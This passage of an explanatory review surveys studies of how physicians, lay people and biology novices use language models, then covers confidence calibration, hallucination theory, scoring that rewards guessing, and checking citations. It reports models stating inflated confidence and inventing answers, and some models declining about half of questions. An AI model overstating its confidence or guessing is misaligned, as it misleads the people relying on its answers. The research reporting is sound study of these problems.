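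The 70 physicians scored 85% on average when the model went first and 82% when it went second. Everett and colleagues give the model's own score as 87% in one place and about 90% in others, so physicians using the model scored between 2 and 8 points lower than the model alone. The difference was not statistically significant. Physicians without the model scored 75%, close to the 74% in the earlier trial.

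That 75% is the score of the first, unaided answers in the group that later saw the model's opinion, not the score of a separate control group. Some of that group's improvement could therefore come from looking at the case again. The comparison with the other group is better, because the researchers assigned sessions at random, but physicians who expect a second chance may put less effort into their first answers. The participants were also more used to language models than those in 2023. The new workflow is a plausible reason for the better scores, but it was not the only change.

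The transcripts also show that an expert's knowledge can make the model less useful. The instructions told GPT-4 to analyse each case before considering the physician's answers. But in a sample of 58 cases, all three of a physician's diagnoses appeared in the model's list 48% of the time when the prompt included them, and only 3% of the time when it did not. If a specialist puts her own theory in the prompt, the model may repeat it with supporting arguments and leave out a possibility she had missed. Asking for a second opinion before giving her own can help her avoid this.

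### Lay people describing symptoms

Physicians in these trials could copy a complete, well-written case into the prompt, whereas patients have to decide what to mention. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024.

Each participant read a scenario as though it were happening to them. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to choose one of five responses, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the best response to each, and four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions. Some participants discussed the scenario with GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever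 they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, a gap of at least 60 points. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using models, which works out to a rate of about 48% if the model users' rate is taken as 34.5%.

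The gap was smaller in choosing a response. The models alone chose correctly 56.3% of the time, while people using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

Part of the 60-point gap may come from the scoring, which counted an answer as correct if it included any relevant condition, no matter how many wrong ones it also included. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, and a model that lists five has more chances to be right. This problem does not affect the 12-point gap, because the choice of response allowed only one answer.

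Bean and colleagues also checked how often a relevant condition came up at any point in the conversations:

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

On average, a relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations. About 26 points of the gap therefore arose before the model mentioned one, and at least 34 points arose afterwards, when participants wrote their final answers.

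The researchers read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario, to see what went wrong. In 16, the participant's first message gave only part of the information needed. Seven of these participants mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked. One participant whose scenario described gallstones left out where the pain was, how bad it was and how often it came, details that would have pointed towards the diagnosis.

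The most serious example involves a thunderclap headache, which is an emergency. Two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as a case of inconsistent answers to very similar messages, but only the participant who got the correct advice had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly. A doctor would know to ask about that, and the model arguably should have asked too, since the symptoms both participants described were worrying enough.

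Some failures had little to do with missing information. In two conversations, the model began with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones when the participant gave more details. In two others, it wrote mostly about a minor term, such as "Saudi Arabia". Several participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which gave the model less reason to mention anything else.

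Participants then had to choose among the models' suggestions. The models named an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were relevant. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were relevant, so participants were only slightly better than the models at leaving out irrelevant ones. One participant explained their choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

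The researchers also repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient. They told it that it had no medical knowledge and should describe the symptoms in everyday language. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did. The difference suggests a user who reads the scenario carefully and passes on more of it can get much better results. It could also mean that GPT-4o used medical knowledge despite the instruction, for example when it chose among the suggestions.

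The participants were acting out a scenario for a small payment. A real patient would care more about the answer and could report a symptom that no scenario mentions, but might also be frightened or in pain. The models date from 2024, and Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to score higher on their own. They leave open whether this will help users or only widen the gap between the models' scores alone and the scores of people using them.

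### Novices with more time and newer models

Novices in biology got much more from models in a trial that gave them hours for each task. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave tasks done entirely on a computer ("in silico") to people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Participants could use several models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and compare their answers. For comparison, either the same people did other tasks with only the internet, or a separate group did.

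According to the paper's summary, novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. Adjusted accuracy was about 5% without a model and just over 17% with one, which is closer to 3.4 times. This is still a large improvement, and novices with models did better on seven of the eight sets of tasks. On the eighth, the researchers had given all participants the most important scientific paper, so those without a model already had much of what they needed.

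Some of the tests also allow a comparison with models alone. The user gap varied widely:

| Kind of test | Novices with models | Models alone | User gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology methods | 25.3% | 49.2% | 23.9 |
| General biology research | 42.2% | 60.5% | 18.3 |
| Laboratory work with pathogens | 41.3% | 41.1% (average model) | −0.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions | 27.8% | 21.1% (best model) | −6.7 |

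The last row is a rare case in which people and models together outperformed the best model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that working back and forth with a model is especially useful on open-ended questions. But the novices may have done better because they could spend up to four hours on a question, compare several models and search the web, and because a few of them found questions from this exam posted online in full. The result also depends on only 18 questions, each answered by one person.

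The novices with models outscored biology experts on three of the four tests for which the researchers had expert scores. On virology troubleshooting, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without them, while experts scored 22.2%. On molecular biology methods, experts scored 32.5% and novices with models scored 25.3%. But the experts worked without models and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while novices had up to an hour and a half on these tests, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well experts would have done with the same models and time.

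The written tests had only ten participants, mostly from fields such as English, psychology and film. Some people in the trial had evaluated language models or written prompts professionally. Another 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds did the programming tasks, usually one each. An effect as large as the overall uplift is unlikely to be due to chance, but ten people are too few to show how novices in general use models.

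A trial in a real laboratory found much less benefit. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 novices work independently for eight weeks on five practical tasks, from measuring small volumes of liquid to growing cells. Everyone first got four hours of training in using language models. The researchers then randomly assigned half to use models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as well as the internet, and the other half to use only the internet.

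Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the main sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Before the trial, the researchers had assumed rates of about 40% and 19%. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so it could easily have missed a real benefit.

Other results suggest a modest uplift. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without (P = 0.059). People with models also got further through almost every stage of the work. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical analysis after the trial and estimated that access to models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

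The user gap cannot be calculated for this trial because a chatbot cannot do lab work by itself. The trial does test tacit know-how. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like in a dish. Participants could have sent the models photographs of their own work, but 40% never uploaded an image. The models also had limits that no prompting could have overcome. They gave usable instructions for growing cells but often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for another task.

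### What scientists report about their own work

Hong and colleagues suggest that trained researchers can benefit from a model where the novices in their study did not, because trained researchers can ask precise questions, notice wrong answers and know what to ask next. Their study did not test this, but some mathematicians and scientists have described their own work with models in enough detail to show what that benefit might look like.

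The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave one such account on his blog in September 2025. He and a colleague, Freek Witteveen, were stuck on a step in a proof about quantum computing, where they needed to show that a certain quantity could not stay extremely close to 1 for long. Aaronson asked GPT-5, which after a few minutes gave a confident, plausible but wrong answer. He recognized the error and explained it. After several rounds like this, within about half an hour, GPT-5 suggested a function that captured how close the quantity was to 1, and the two researchers checked that it worked. Aaronson thought they would have found a solution on their own in a week or two. He also thought that GPT-5's training data might have contained something similar, which would make this a good example of latent expertise.

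The mathematician Terence Tao described a similar exchange in October 2025. He already had a theoretical argument that the answer to a question about whole numbers was no, but he needed specific values to prove it. He first asked a model for a program to search for them, but the search would have taken too long. He then worked through the calculation with the model step by step until it produced suitable values, and confirmed them with a short program he could check himself. The model also caught several mathematical mistakes in his requests.

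These cases best support Mollick's view of experts. Both mathematicians could state the problem exactly, recognise a bad answer or a hopeless approach, and redirect the model. Someone who knew no mathematics would probably have accepted GPT-5's first answer or given up.

Accounts like these cannot show how often the method works, because people are more likely to write about one success than about ten failures. They also cannot show how much the expert's guidance contributed. GPT-5 might have found the same function if Aaronson had only replied "That is wrong, try again", or if he had asked the original question 20 times. Anyone with his transcript could test this, but the test would not show how much expertise went into the original question, which already reduced a problem in quantum computing to a precise statement about one quantity.

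Anthropic's enzyme system is harder to classify. If the company's scientists gave Claude as little direction as they said, they used their expertise mainly to choose the problem and recognise that the result was interesting.

### Prompting, missing information and rejected advice

Three explanations of the user gap recur in these trials: people prompt badly, leave out information the model needs, or reject correct advice. Each would give experts a different kind of advantage.

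Goh and colleagues discuss poor prompting as the explanation for the gap in their diagnostic trial. The main evidence is that GPT-4 scored 92% with the researchers' prompt, and that physicians did better once Everett and colleagues had taken over most of the prompting. The narrow questions that some of the lay participants asked also fit this explanation. But if bad prompts held back the physicians in 2023, their expertise in medicine was not enough for them to write good ones. That counts against the simple version of Mollick's claim, although he expects experts to experiment with a model over time, and the physicians had little chance to do so in an hour with unfamiliar software.

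Novices do not seem to do better just by prompting more. In the laboratory trial, everyone had learned the basics of prompting, but novices who used the models more were not clearly more likely to succeed at growing cells. This result is hard to interpret because people who are struggling may ask more questions.

Missing information matters most when the user has to decide what to report. The lay participants had every relevant detail in front of them but left some out because they didn't know which were important. A doctor describing the same patient would probably mention how quickly the headache began. The physicians' trials gave experts little opportunity to use this advantage, because the case already contained the important findings. Missing information therefore probably explains little of the gap in those trials, unless physicians typed in a summary instead of the whole case.

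Rejected advice is the likeliest explanation for what happened at the end of the lay conversations. A rough calculation shows how much it might matter. A relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations and appeared in at most 34.5% of final answers. If participants named relevant conditions only when the model had mentioned them, they kept about half:

0.69 × 0.50 ≈ 0.345

Now suppose every participant had described the symptoms so well that the models did as well as with the full scenario, but still kept relevant conditions only half the time:

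0.949 × 0.50 ≈ 0.47, or 47%

If participants had instead kept every relevant condition the models mentioned, without describing the symptoms any better, the result would have been 69%. On these figures, better choices would have helped more than better descriptions. But the two are related, because a model given a full description may state the right condition more firmly and list fewer wrong ones, which makes choosing easier.

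The word "rejected" is also a little unfair to the participants. About two-thirds of the conditions the models mentioned were not relevant, so they had good reason not to accept every suggestion. Many may not have recognised which one mattered.

Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Most participants (83%) tried to verify what the models told them, and some may have talked themselves out of correct answers. But this is a correlation, and people may also have deferred more on questions where the models gave clear and correct answers.

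Telling everyone to trust the model more would be a poor solution. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review, cites a trial in which a model's wrong advice misled even physicians trained in AI literacy, and experiments in which people reading medical images became much less accurate when the AI's suggestions were wrong. Everett and colleagues found a milder problem. After physicians read the model's opinion, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases but fell in 12. Users therefore need to tell good advice from bad, and experts should have the greatest advantage in doing so.

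The diagnostic trial shows little sign of that advantage. Either GPT-4 usually gave the physicians the right diagnosis and they must often have preferred a worse one of their own, or it usually did not, probably because of their prompts. Goh and colleagues saved the transcripts, so someone could count how often GPT-4 named the best diagnosis and the physician then chose another. That count would be better evidence of the cause of the gap than the overall scores are.

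### Experts and novices on the same tasks

None of the trials described here gave experts and novices the same tasks and the same model. The physicians' gap was about 16 points and the lay participants' was 60, but this difference doesn't show that experts use models better, because the two groups had different cases, models and scoring. The lay participants also did not have to write out the evidence for and against each diagnosis.

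The small diagnostic trial found no evidence that attending physicians gained more from GPT-4 than residents, and *From Tool to Teammate* found no significant difference by years of experience. Among the laboratory novices, previous experience of biology did not clearly change how much the models helped them grow cells. This is the closest evidence, but it covers a narrow range of expertise, since a resident is already a doctor and everyone in the laboratory was a beginner. The study of Claude Code users that Mollick cites did link success to knowledge of the subject, but people who know a subject may also choose better problems or succeed more often without a model.

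A proper comparison would need experts and novices, each with and without the model, and the model alone. Even then, "getting more out of a model" could mean several things. Suppose the model scores 80 alone and the people score as follows:

| | Without the model | With the model | Uplift | User gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 70 | 85 | 15 | −5 |
| Novices | 20 | 60 | 40 | 20 |

The experts finish with higher scores than both the novices and the model, but the novices improve far more. Neither result shows which group was better at drawing expertise out of the model, because experts can score well by using what they already know, and novices have more room to improve.

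Graders could measure elicitation more directly by scoring only what the model wrote for each person, not the person's final answer. They would have to watch for experts who put the answer into the prompt, perhaps by using cases that the experts had failed to solve unaided. Researchers could also swap the conversations, so that novices choose an answer after reading an expert's conversation and experts choose one after reading a novice's. If novices then did almost as well as the experts whose conversations they read, the experts' advantage would come mainly from prompting. If the novices still chose badly, the advantage would come from judging the answer, and sharing experts' prompts would help novices little.

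## How well a model's confidence tracks its accuracy

Many participants in those trials had trouble telling good advice from bad. A model could help them by giving each answer a confidence level that reflects how likely the answer is to be correct.

Confidence is calibrated if it matches the share of answers that are correct. On days when a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. The table shows an invented model that answers 100 questions:

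| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 0 points |
| 70% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 10 points |
| 90% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 20 points |

The model is calibrated at 50% and overconfident above that. The expected calibration error averages the differences, weighted by the number of answers:

0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 13 points

Calibration alone does not make confidence useful. If the model gave every answer a confidence of 63%, its calibration error would be zero, because 63 of its 100 answers are correct, but users could not tell which answers to check. Confidence should also be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, which is called discrimination. Researchers measure it much as *Inside-Out* measured knowledge, by taking pairs of one correct and one wrong answer and calculating the share in which the correct answer has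 the higher confidence, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 50%. The model in the table reaches only 59%, because it was 90% confident in 15 of its 37 wrong answers.

### Token probabilities, self-assessment and stated confidence

Researchers can measure a model's confidence in several ways. They can read the token probability, which is the probability the model gives to the text of its answer. They can use self-assessment, in which the model judges its own answer, as with P(True) in *Inside-Out*. Or they can have the model state its confidence in words or as a percentage. Chatbot users normally see only stated confidence, which the model generates like any other text, so it may write "90% sure" just because people often write that.

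*How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the probabilities of three early models, T5, BART and GPT-2, were calibrated on question answering, and concluded with "a relatively emphatic no". *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) reported much better results for Anthropic's base models, which had up to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models' token probabilities were well calibrated. Calibration improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt, but got worse when the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above".

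Token probabilities work less well on open questions because a model divides its probability among different wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". Kadavath and colleagues therefore asked models to estimate the probability that their own answers were correct. These estimates were well calibrated when the prompt included examples of such judgements, and less so without them. Showing a model several of its other answers before it judged one also helped.

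The researchers also trained models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly before seeing any proposed answer. This worked well on questions like those in the training set, but models trained on trivia were poorly calibrated when predicting their success at arithmetic or programming. An expert who has learned when to trust a model on facts should likewise be careful about extending that trust to another kind of task.

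### What post-training does to confidence

Most of those results concern base models. Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained further on human preferences looked badly calibrated at first, but that a single temperature adjustment largely fixed this on several tests. The software divides a model's scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. With two options, a temperature of 2 replaces the odds with their square root, so a probability of 98% (odds of 49:1) becomes 87.5% (7:1). The fix suggests that the further training had exaggerated the models' confidence without destroying the information behind it.

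*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reviews later evidence that post-training harms the calibration of token probabilities. One likely cause is the reward model, which scores answers during training in place of human raters. Reward models often give higher scores to confident answers, whether or not those answers are correct. Some of the studies reviewed in the paper found that stated confidence is better calibrated than token probabilities after post-training, but others found that stated confidence is still too high.

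*Mind the Confidence Gap* (2025) found that larger models were better calibrated than small ones but still overconfident on open questions. The small models often assigned 80% to 100% confidence to wrong answers.

The stated confidence of reasoning models also tracks their accuracy poorly. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) describes models trained by reinforcement learning with automatic checks as systematically overconfident. Their stated confidence clusters around the same few values whether an answer is right or wrong, so a user who sees "95%" on nearly every answer learns little about which ones are correct.

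Training can make a model's stated confidence track its accuracy more closely. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) first trained models to state confidence figures based on their own sampled attempts, then used reinforcement learning. Both calibration and discrimination improved across 16 benchmarks. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), training led a model to state low confidence for most of its wrong answers. The paper concludes that the pretrained model already had the underlying signal and that training improved how the model expressed it.

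*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traced much of the excess confidence to a small set of a model's internal components, and adjusting only ten of them improved calibration considerably. This supports the view that overconfidence is partly a failure to express information the model has, much like the hidden knowledge that probes can read. These remedies are mainly for developers, though.

### Why models invent answers

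In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining would produce hallucinations even if the training text contained no errors. They compare writing statements with the task of judging whether a given statement is valid. Half the statements in their imaginary test are valid, and the other half are random picks from the set of plausible errors, E. Any language model can take this test if it counts a statement as valid whenever it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. They prove that:

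writing error ≥ 2 × judging error − |V|/|E| − δ

|V| is the number of valid statements. δ compares two totals for the statements that the model counts as valid: the probability that the model gives them and their actual share of the training distribution. If these differ, rescaling the model's probabilities would lower −log p, so pretraining tends to keep δ small.

The factor of 2 comes from errors that the model classifies as valid. Each makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much.

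Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates an equal chance. With 364 possible errors, the cutoff for counting a date as valid is 1/364. Each date's probability of 1/365 is below that, so the model counts every date as invalid and misjudges the valid half of the test. Its judging error is 50%, and δ is zero because no date passes. The formula then gives a writing error of at least 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%, which matches the model's actual rate of 364 wrong dates out of 365.

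The argument implies a minimum error rate for arbitrary facts such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The argument draws on Alan Turing's estimate that when many items in a sample appear only once, many others have probably not appeared at all. The share of facts that appear once therefore indicates how often a question will be about a fact missing from the training data.

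The full theorem subtracts correction terms, which matter when there are few training examples. With no miscalibration, the minimum in this case is about 19% for a billion examples but only about 8% for a million. Much specialist detail is probably rare and arbitrary in the same way.

Some invented answers have causes other than rarity. DeepSeek-V3, which reads tokens instead of letters, repeatedly said that "DEEPSEEK" contains two or three Ds. A reasoning model that spelled the word out counted correctly. Models also invent references to books and articles, even though real ones tend to appear in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this happens because neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do.

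### How marking schemes reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" instead of inventing a date. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this because they give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with probability p of being right therefore has an expected score of p, which is never lower than the zero for abstaining.

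Now suppose that a wrong answer costs L points. The expected score of a guess becomes:

p − L(1 − p)

This is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 3 points, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right:

| Chance of being right | Expected score with no penalty | Expected score if a wrong answer costs 3 | Score for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
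| 10% | 0.10 | −2.60 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.50 | −1.00 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0 |

Two models might know the answers to the same 60 of 100 questions, but one abstains on the remaining 40 while the other guesses and gets 10 of them right. If wrong answers carry no penalty, the guesser scores 70 and the abstainer 60. If each wrong answer loses 3 points, the guesser's 30 wrong answers bring its score down to −20, while the abstainer still scores 60. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

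Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, used 4,326 short factual questions to test a safeguard on four models. The safeguard made a model abstain if two of its answers to a question disagreed. Under ordinary scoring it looked harmful, because GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%. When each wrong answer lost a point, the safeguard raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.28.

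The researchers also put the marking scheme in the prompt. When the prompt offered Grok 4 half a point for abstaining, which creates the same incentive as a one-point penalty, the model's average score under that penalty rose from 0.02 to 0.22 without the safeguard. Users may therefore get more cautious answers by telling a model how serious a mistake would be. But with stated incentives equivalent to penalties of 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than if they had never answered.

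Telling a model to make its best guess when unsure can bring out latent knowledge. With this instruction, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 37% to 46%, while the other three models' accuracy changed by at most one point. Some of Claude's extra correct answers may be lucky guesses, but it had probably been abstaining on some facts it could recall. A model that abstains more readily makes fewer errors but leaves more of its knowledge latent.

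### Objections to this account

The theory's definition of an error is open to question. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version by Kalai and Vempala has no real concept of truth, because it counts a statement as a fact only if the source of the training documents could produce it. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating if it correctly inferred something that Wikipedia does not contain. The 2025 paper avoids this problem by allowing any division of plausible statements into valid ones and errors. We can still learn little about expert inferences from the results for birthdays, because they assume facts with no pattern to learn.

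OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the research for general readers, rejects some researchers' claim that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can abstain. The theorem applies to models that are calibrated as predictors of text. A model that says "I don't know" much more often than the phrase appears in its training text is badly calibrated in that sense, but its confidence in the answers it gives can still match how often they are right.

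Kalai and colleagues argue that better models and web search alone won't eliminate the problem, because some questions will always be unanswerable and ordinary scoring still rewards a guess when a search finds nothing.

It is less certain that marking schemes are the main reason hallucinations persist. The experiment shows that accuracy scores put a cautious model at a disadvantage, but not that developers have rejected cautious models because of those scores. Reward models that favour confident answers could cause overconfidence even if every benchmark penalised errors. Developers can also choose caution despite the benchmarks. *Jais 3* (2026), a developer's report on its own Arabic and English models, states that these models usually abstain when they cannot answer correctly. Two of the three frontier models in its comparison guessed on almost every such question.

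Penalties can also make a model too cautious. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both gave acceptable answers to 38.8% of questions, but Llama hallucinated on 30.0% and Gemma on 58.7%, because Llama abstained far more often. However, GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half the questions, which the paper describes as a serious limit on their usefulness.

### A test that penalises wrong answers

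*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 questions on subjects including law, health, business and software. Models answer without searching the web, and their prompt states that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly. One question, which *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reproduces, asks in what year the philosopher Paul Redding introduced the phrase "the myth of the endogenously given".

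The test reports three measures:

accuracy = correct answers ÷ all questions

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ questions not answered correctly

index = 100 × (correct answers − wrong answers) ÷ all questions

It is easy to misread the hallucination rate as the share of answers that are wrong. It actually shows how often a model answers wrongly when it fails to give the right answer, instead of abstaining or giving a partly correct answer. In the table, the last column uses the formulas to work out what share of a model's answers were wrong, leaving out partly correct ones. The formulas also supply the hallucination rates marked "about" and the two negative index scores:

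| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Index | Wrong share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high), 2025 | 39% | 81% | −10 | 56% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus, 2025 | 36% | about 49% | 5 | 46% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, 2025 | 16% | 26% | −6 | 58% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh), 2026 | 57% | about 86% | 20 | 39% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max), 2026 | 68% | about 69% | 46 | 24% |

The GPT-5.5 figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results page, and the Fable 5.1 figures come from the newer *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The version change seems to have made little difference for Fable 5.1, which scored 43 on the index with 67% accuracy under the earlier version.

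Claude 4.5 Haiku's results show why the measures need to be kept separate. It had by far the lowest hallucination rate in the table, but more than half of its answers were wrong because it had learned so few of the facts tested. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on the newer test, but it gives a wrong answer in about two-thirds of the cases where it lacks the right one. Wrong answers have become less common mainly because the best models have learned more facts, and much less because they are better at recognising when they lack the right answer.

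Gemini 4 Carbon leads the newer index with 54 points. No model's accuracy exceeds 68%, so Gemini answered at most about 14% of all questions wrongly, and its hallucination rate is at most about 44%. It therefore guesses less readily than Fable 5.1.

These error rates do not apply to everyday questions, because Jackson and colleagues selected questions that are hard for leading models and that only an expert should be able to answer. The questions also have short factual answers, so the test does not show whether a model can recognise a poor lesson plan or a weak legal argument.

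### What people infer from an answer

Even accurate confidence is of little use if the reader can't tell what it is. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked 301 people in the United States to estimate the chance that a model's answers were correct. Each participant read answers to 40 questions, usually with explanations, but could not see the model's probabilities. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini, all much older than today's leading models.

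With the models' ordinary explanations, people's estimates were much less well calibrated than the models' own probabilities. On multiple-choice questions, they mostly overestimated the models' accuracy. Discrimination also differed widely:

| Model | Discrimination of the model's own confidence | Discrimination of people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM 2 | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78% | 59% |

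The models' probabilities were a fairly useful guide to which answers might be wrong, but the text they wrote showed little of this uncertainty. The explanations may have made this worse. On multiple-choice questions, the researchers first selected the model's most probable answer and then asked the model to explain it, so even a poorly supported answer came with an argument in its favour.

The size of people's overconfidence in the models is less certain. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions to cover a wide range of model confidence, so the models answered only 50% to 63% of them correctly. People used to chatbots doing better on ordinary questions might reasonably have expected higher accuracy. The choice of questions does not explain why people were so poor at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

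A second experiment varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. People trusted answers less when the model wrote "I am not sure" and more when it wrote "I am sure". They also trusted answers more with long explanations than with short ones (medians of 115 and 34 words for GPT-3.5), and more with short explanations than with a bare statement of confidence. The extra text did not help people judge the answers. Their discrimination was 54% with long explanations and 57% with no explanation, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

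Expert prompts are particularly likely to make readers trust an answer more than its accuracy warrants. Asking for a detailed, professional answer may bring out more of what a model knows, but it also produces the kind of text that readers trust more. The expert personas that Xiao and colleagues tested produced longer answers without improving accuracy.

Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a model whose wording matched its internal confidence by keeping only the ratings where, for example, a low-probability answer had come with "I am not sure". Both calibration and discrimination clearly improved. Developers could apply this directly because they have access to the probabilities. A user who asks a chatbot how sure it is may get an inflated figure.

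Better wording did not make the participants' own answers more accurate. Most lacked specialist knowledge, so a warning could alert them to a doubtful answer without helping them find a better one. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

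## Checking answers without knowing the subject

A reader who cannot see how sure a model is has to check the answer itself. The value of a check depends on how often the reader accepts right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. The table shows three hypothetical people who each check 100 answers from a model that is right 80% of the time. The expert rejects 90% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones. One lay user rejects 20% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones, and a more suspicious lay user rejects 60% of each.

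| Person | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 76 | 2 | 97% |
| Lay user | 64 | 16 | 80% |
| Suspicious lay user | 32 | 8 | 80% |

The answers the lay user accepted were exactly as reliable as the ones she started with, so her checking added nothing. The suspicious user rejected 48 right answers without any benefit, because being hard to convince does not help someone who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones.

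The general rule is:

odds that an accepted answer is right = odds before checking × (share of right answers accepted ÷ share of wrong answers accepted)

For the expert, the ratio in brackets is 0.95 ÷ 0.10 = 9.5, which turns odds of 4:1 into 38:1. For both lay users it is 1, which leaves the odds unchanged. The result also depends on the starting odds. If the model were right only 40% of the time, 86% of the answers the same expert accepted would be right, and about one in seven would still be wrong.

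People without the expert's knowledge can try other ways to raise this ratio. Some of these work well on certain kinds of question but fail completely on others.

### Following the citations

When a model cites a source, a reader can check that the source exists and that it supports the sentence. Both checks mostly take patience rather than knowledge of the subject, and they catch many errors. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, had people compare the answers of four AI search engines with the pages they cited. The citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences. Answers that people found more fluent and useful tended to have worse citations, so a reader who checked only the suspicious-looking answers would tend to miss the worst citations.

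Those systems date from early 2023. Wu and colleagues (2025) found a smaller but still large problem in medical answers. In *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*, they report that about 30% of the statements by GPT-4o with web search had no support in the sources it cited.

A correct citation can still mislead someone who doesn't know the subject. Suppose a tenant facing eviction asks a model about her notice, and it cites a real section of a housing law and summarises it accurately. She can confirm all of this and still not know that the section excludes lodgers, or that a later law changed the notice period. The answer may also leave out a relevant court decision, and nothing in it will lead her to that decision.

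### Asking the same question again

A model that invents an answer often invents a different one when asked again, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Adam Kalai's birthday. A user can check for this by asking the question several times and comparing the answers. Each attempt needs a new conversation, because otherwise the model's earlier answer would be part of its prompt and make the same answer more likely.

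Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) turned this into a measurement in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They sample several answers to a question and group those that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a language model judges, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. The semantic entropy is:

SE = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)

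Here p(c) is the share of answers in group c. For ten answers, the entropy is 0 bits if all agree, about 0.47 if nine agree and one differs, and log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 if all differ. High entropy is a warning that the model is probably making something up.

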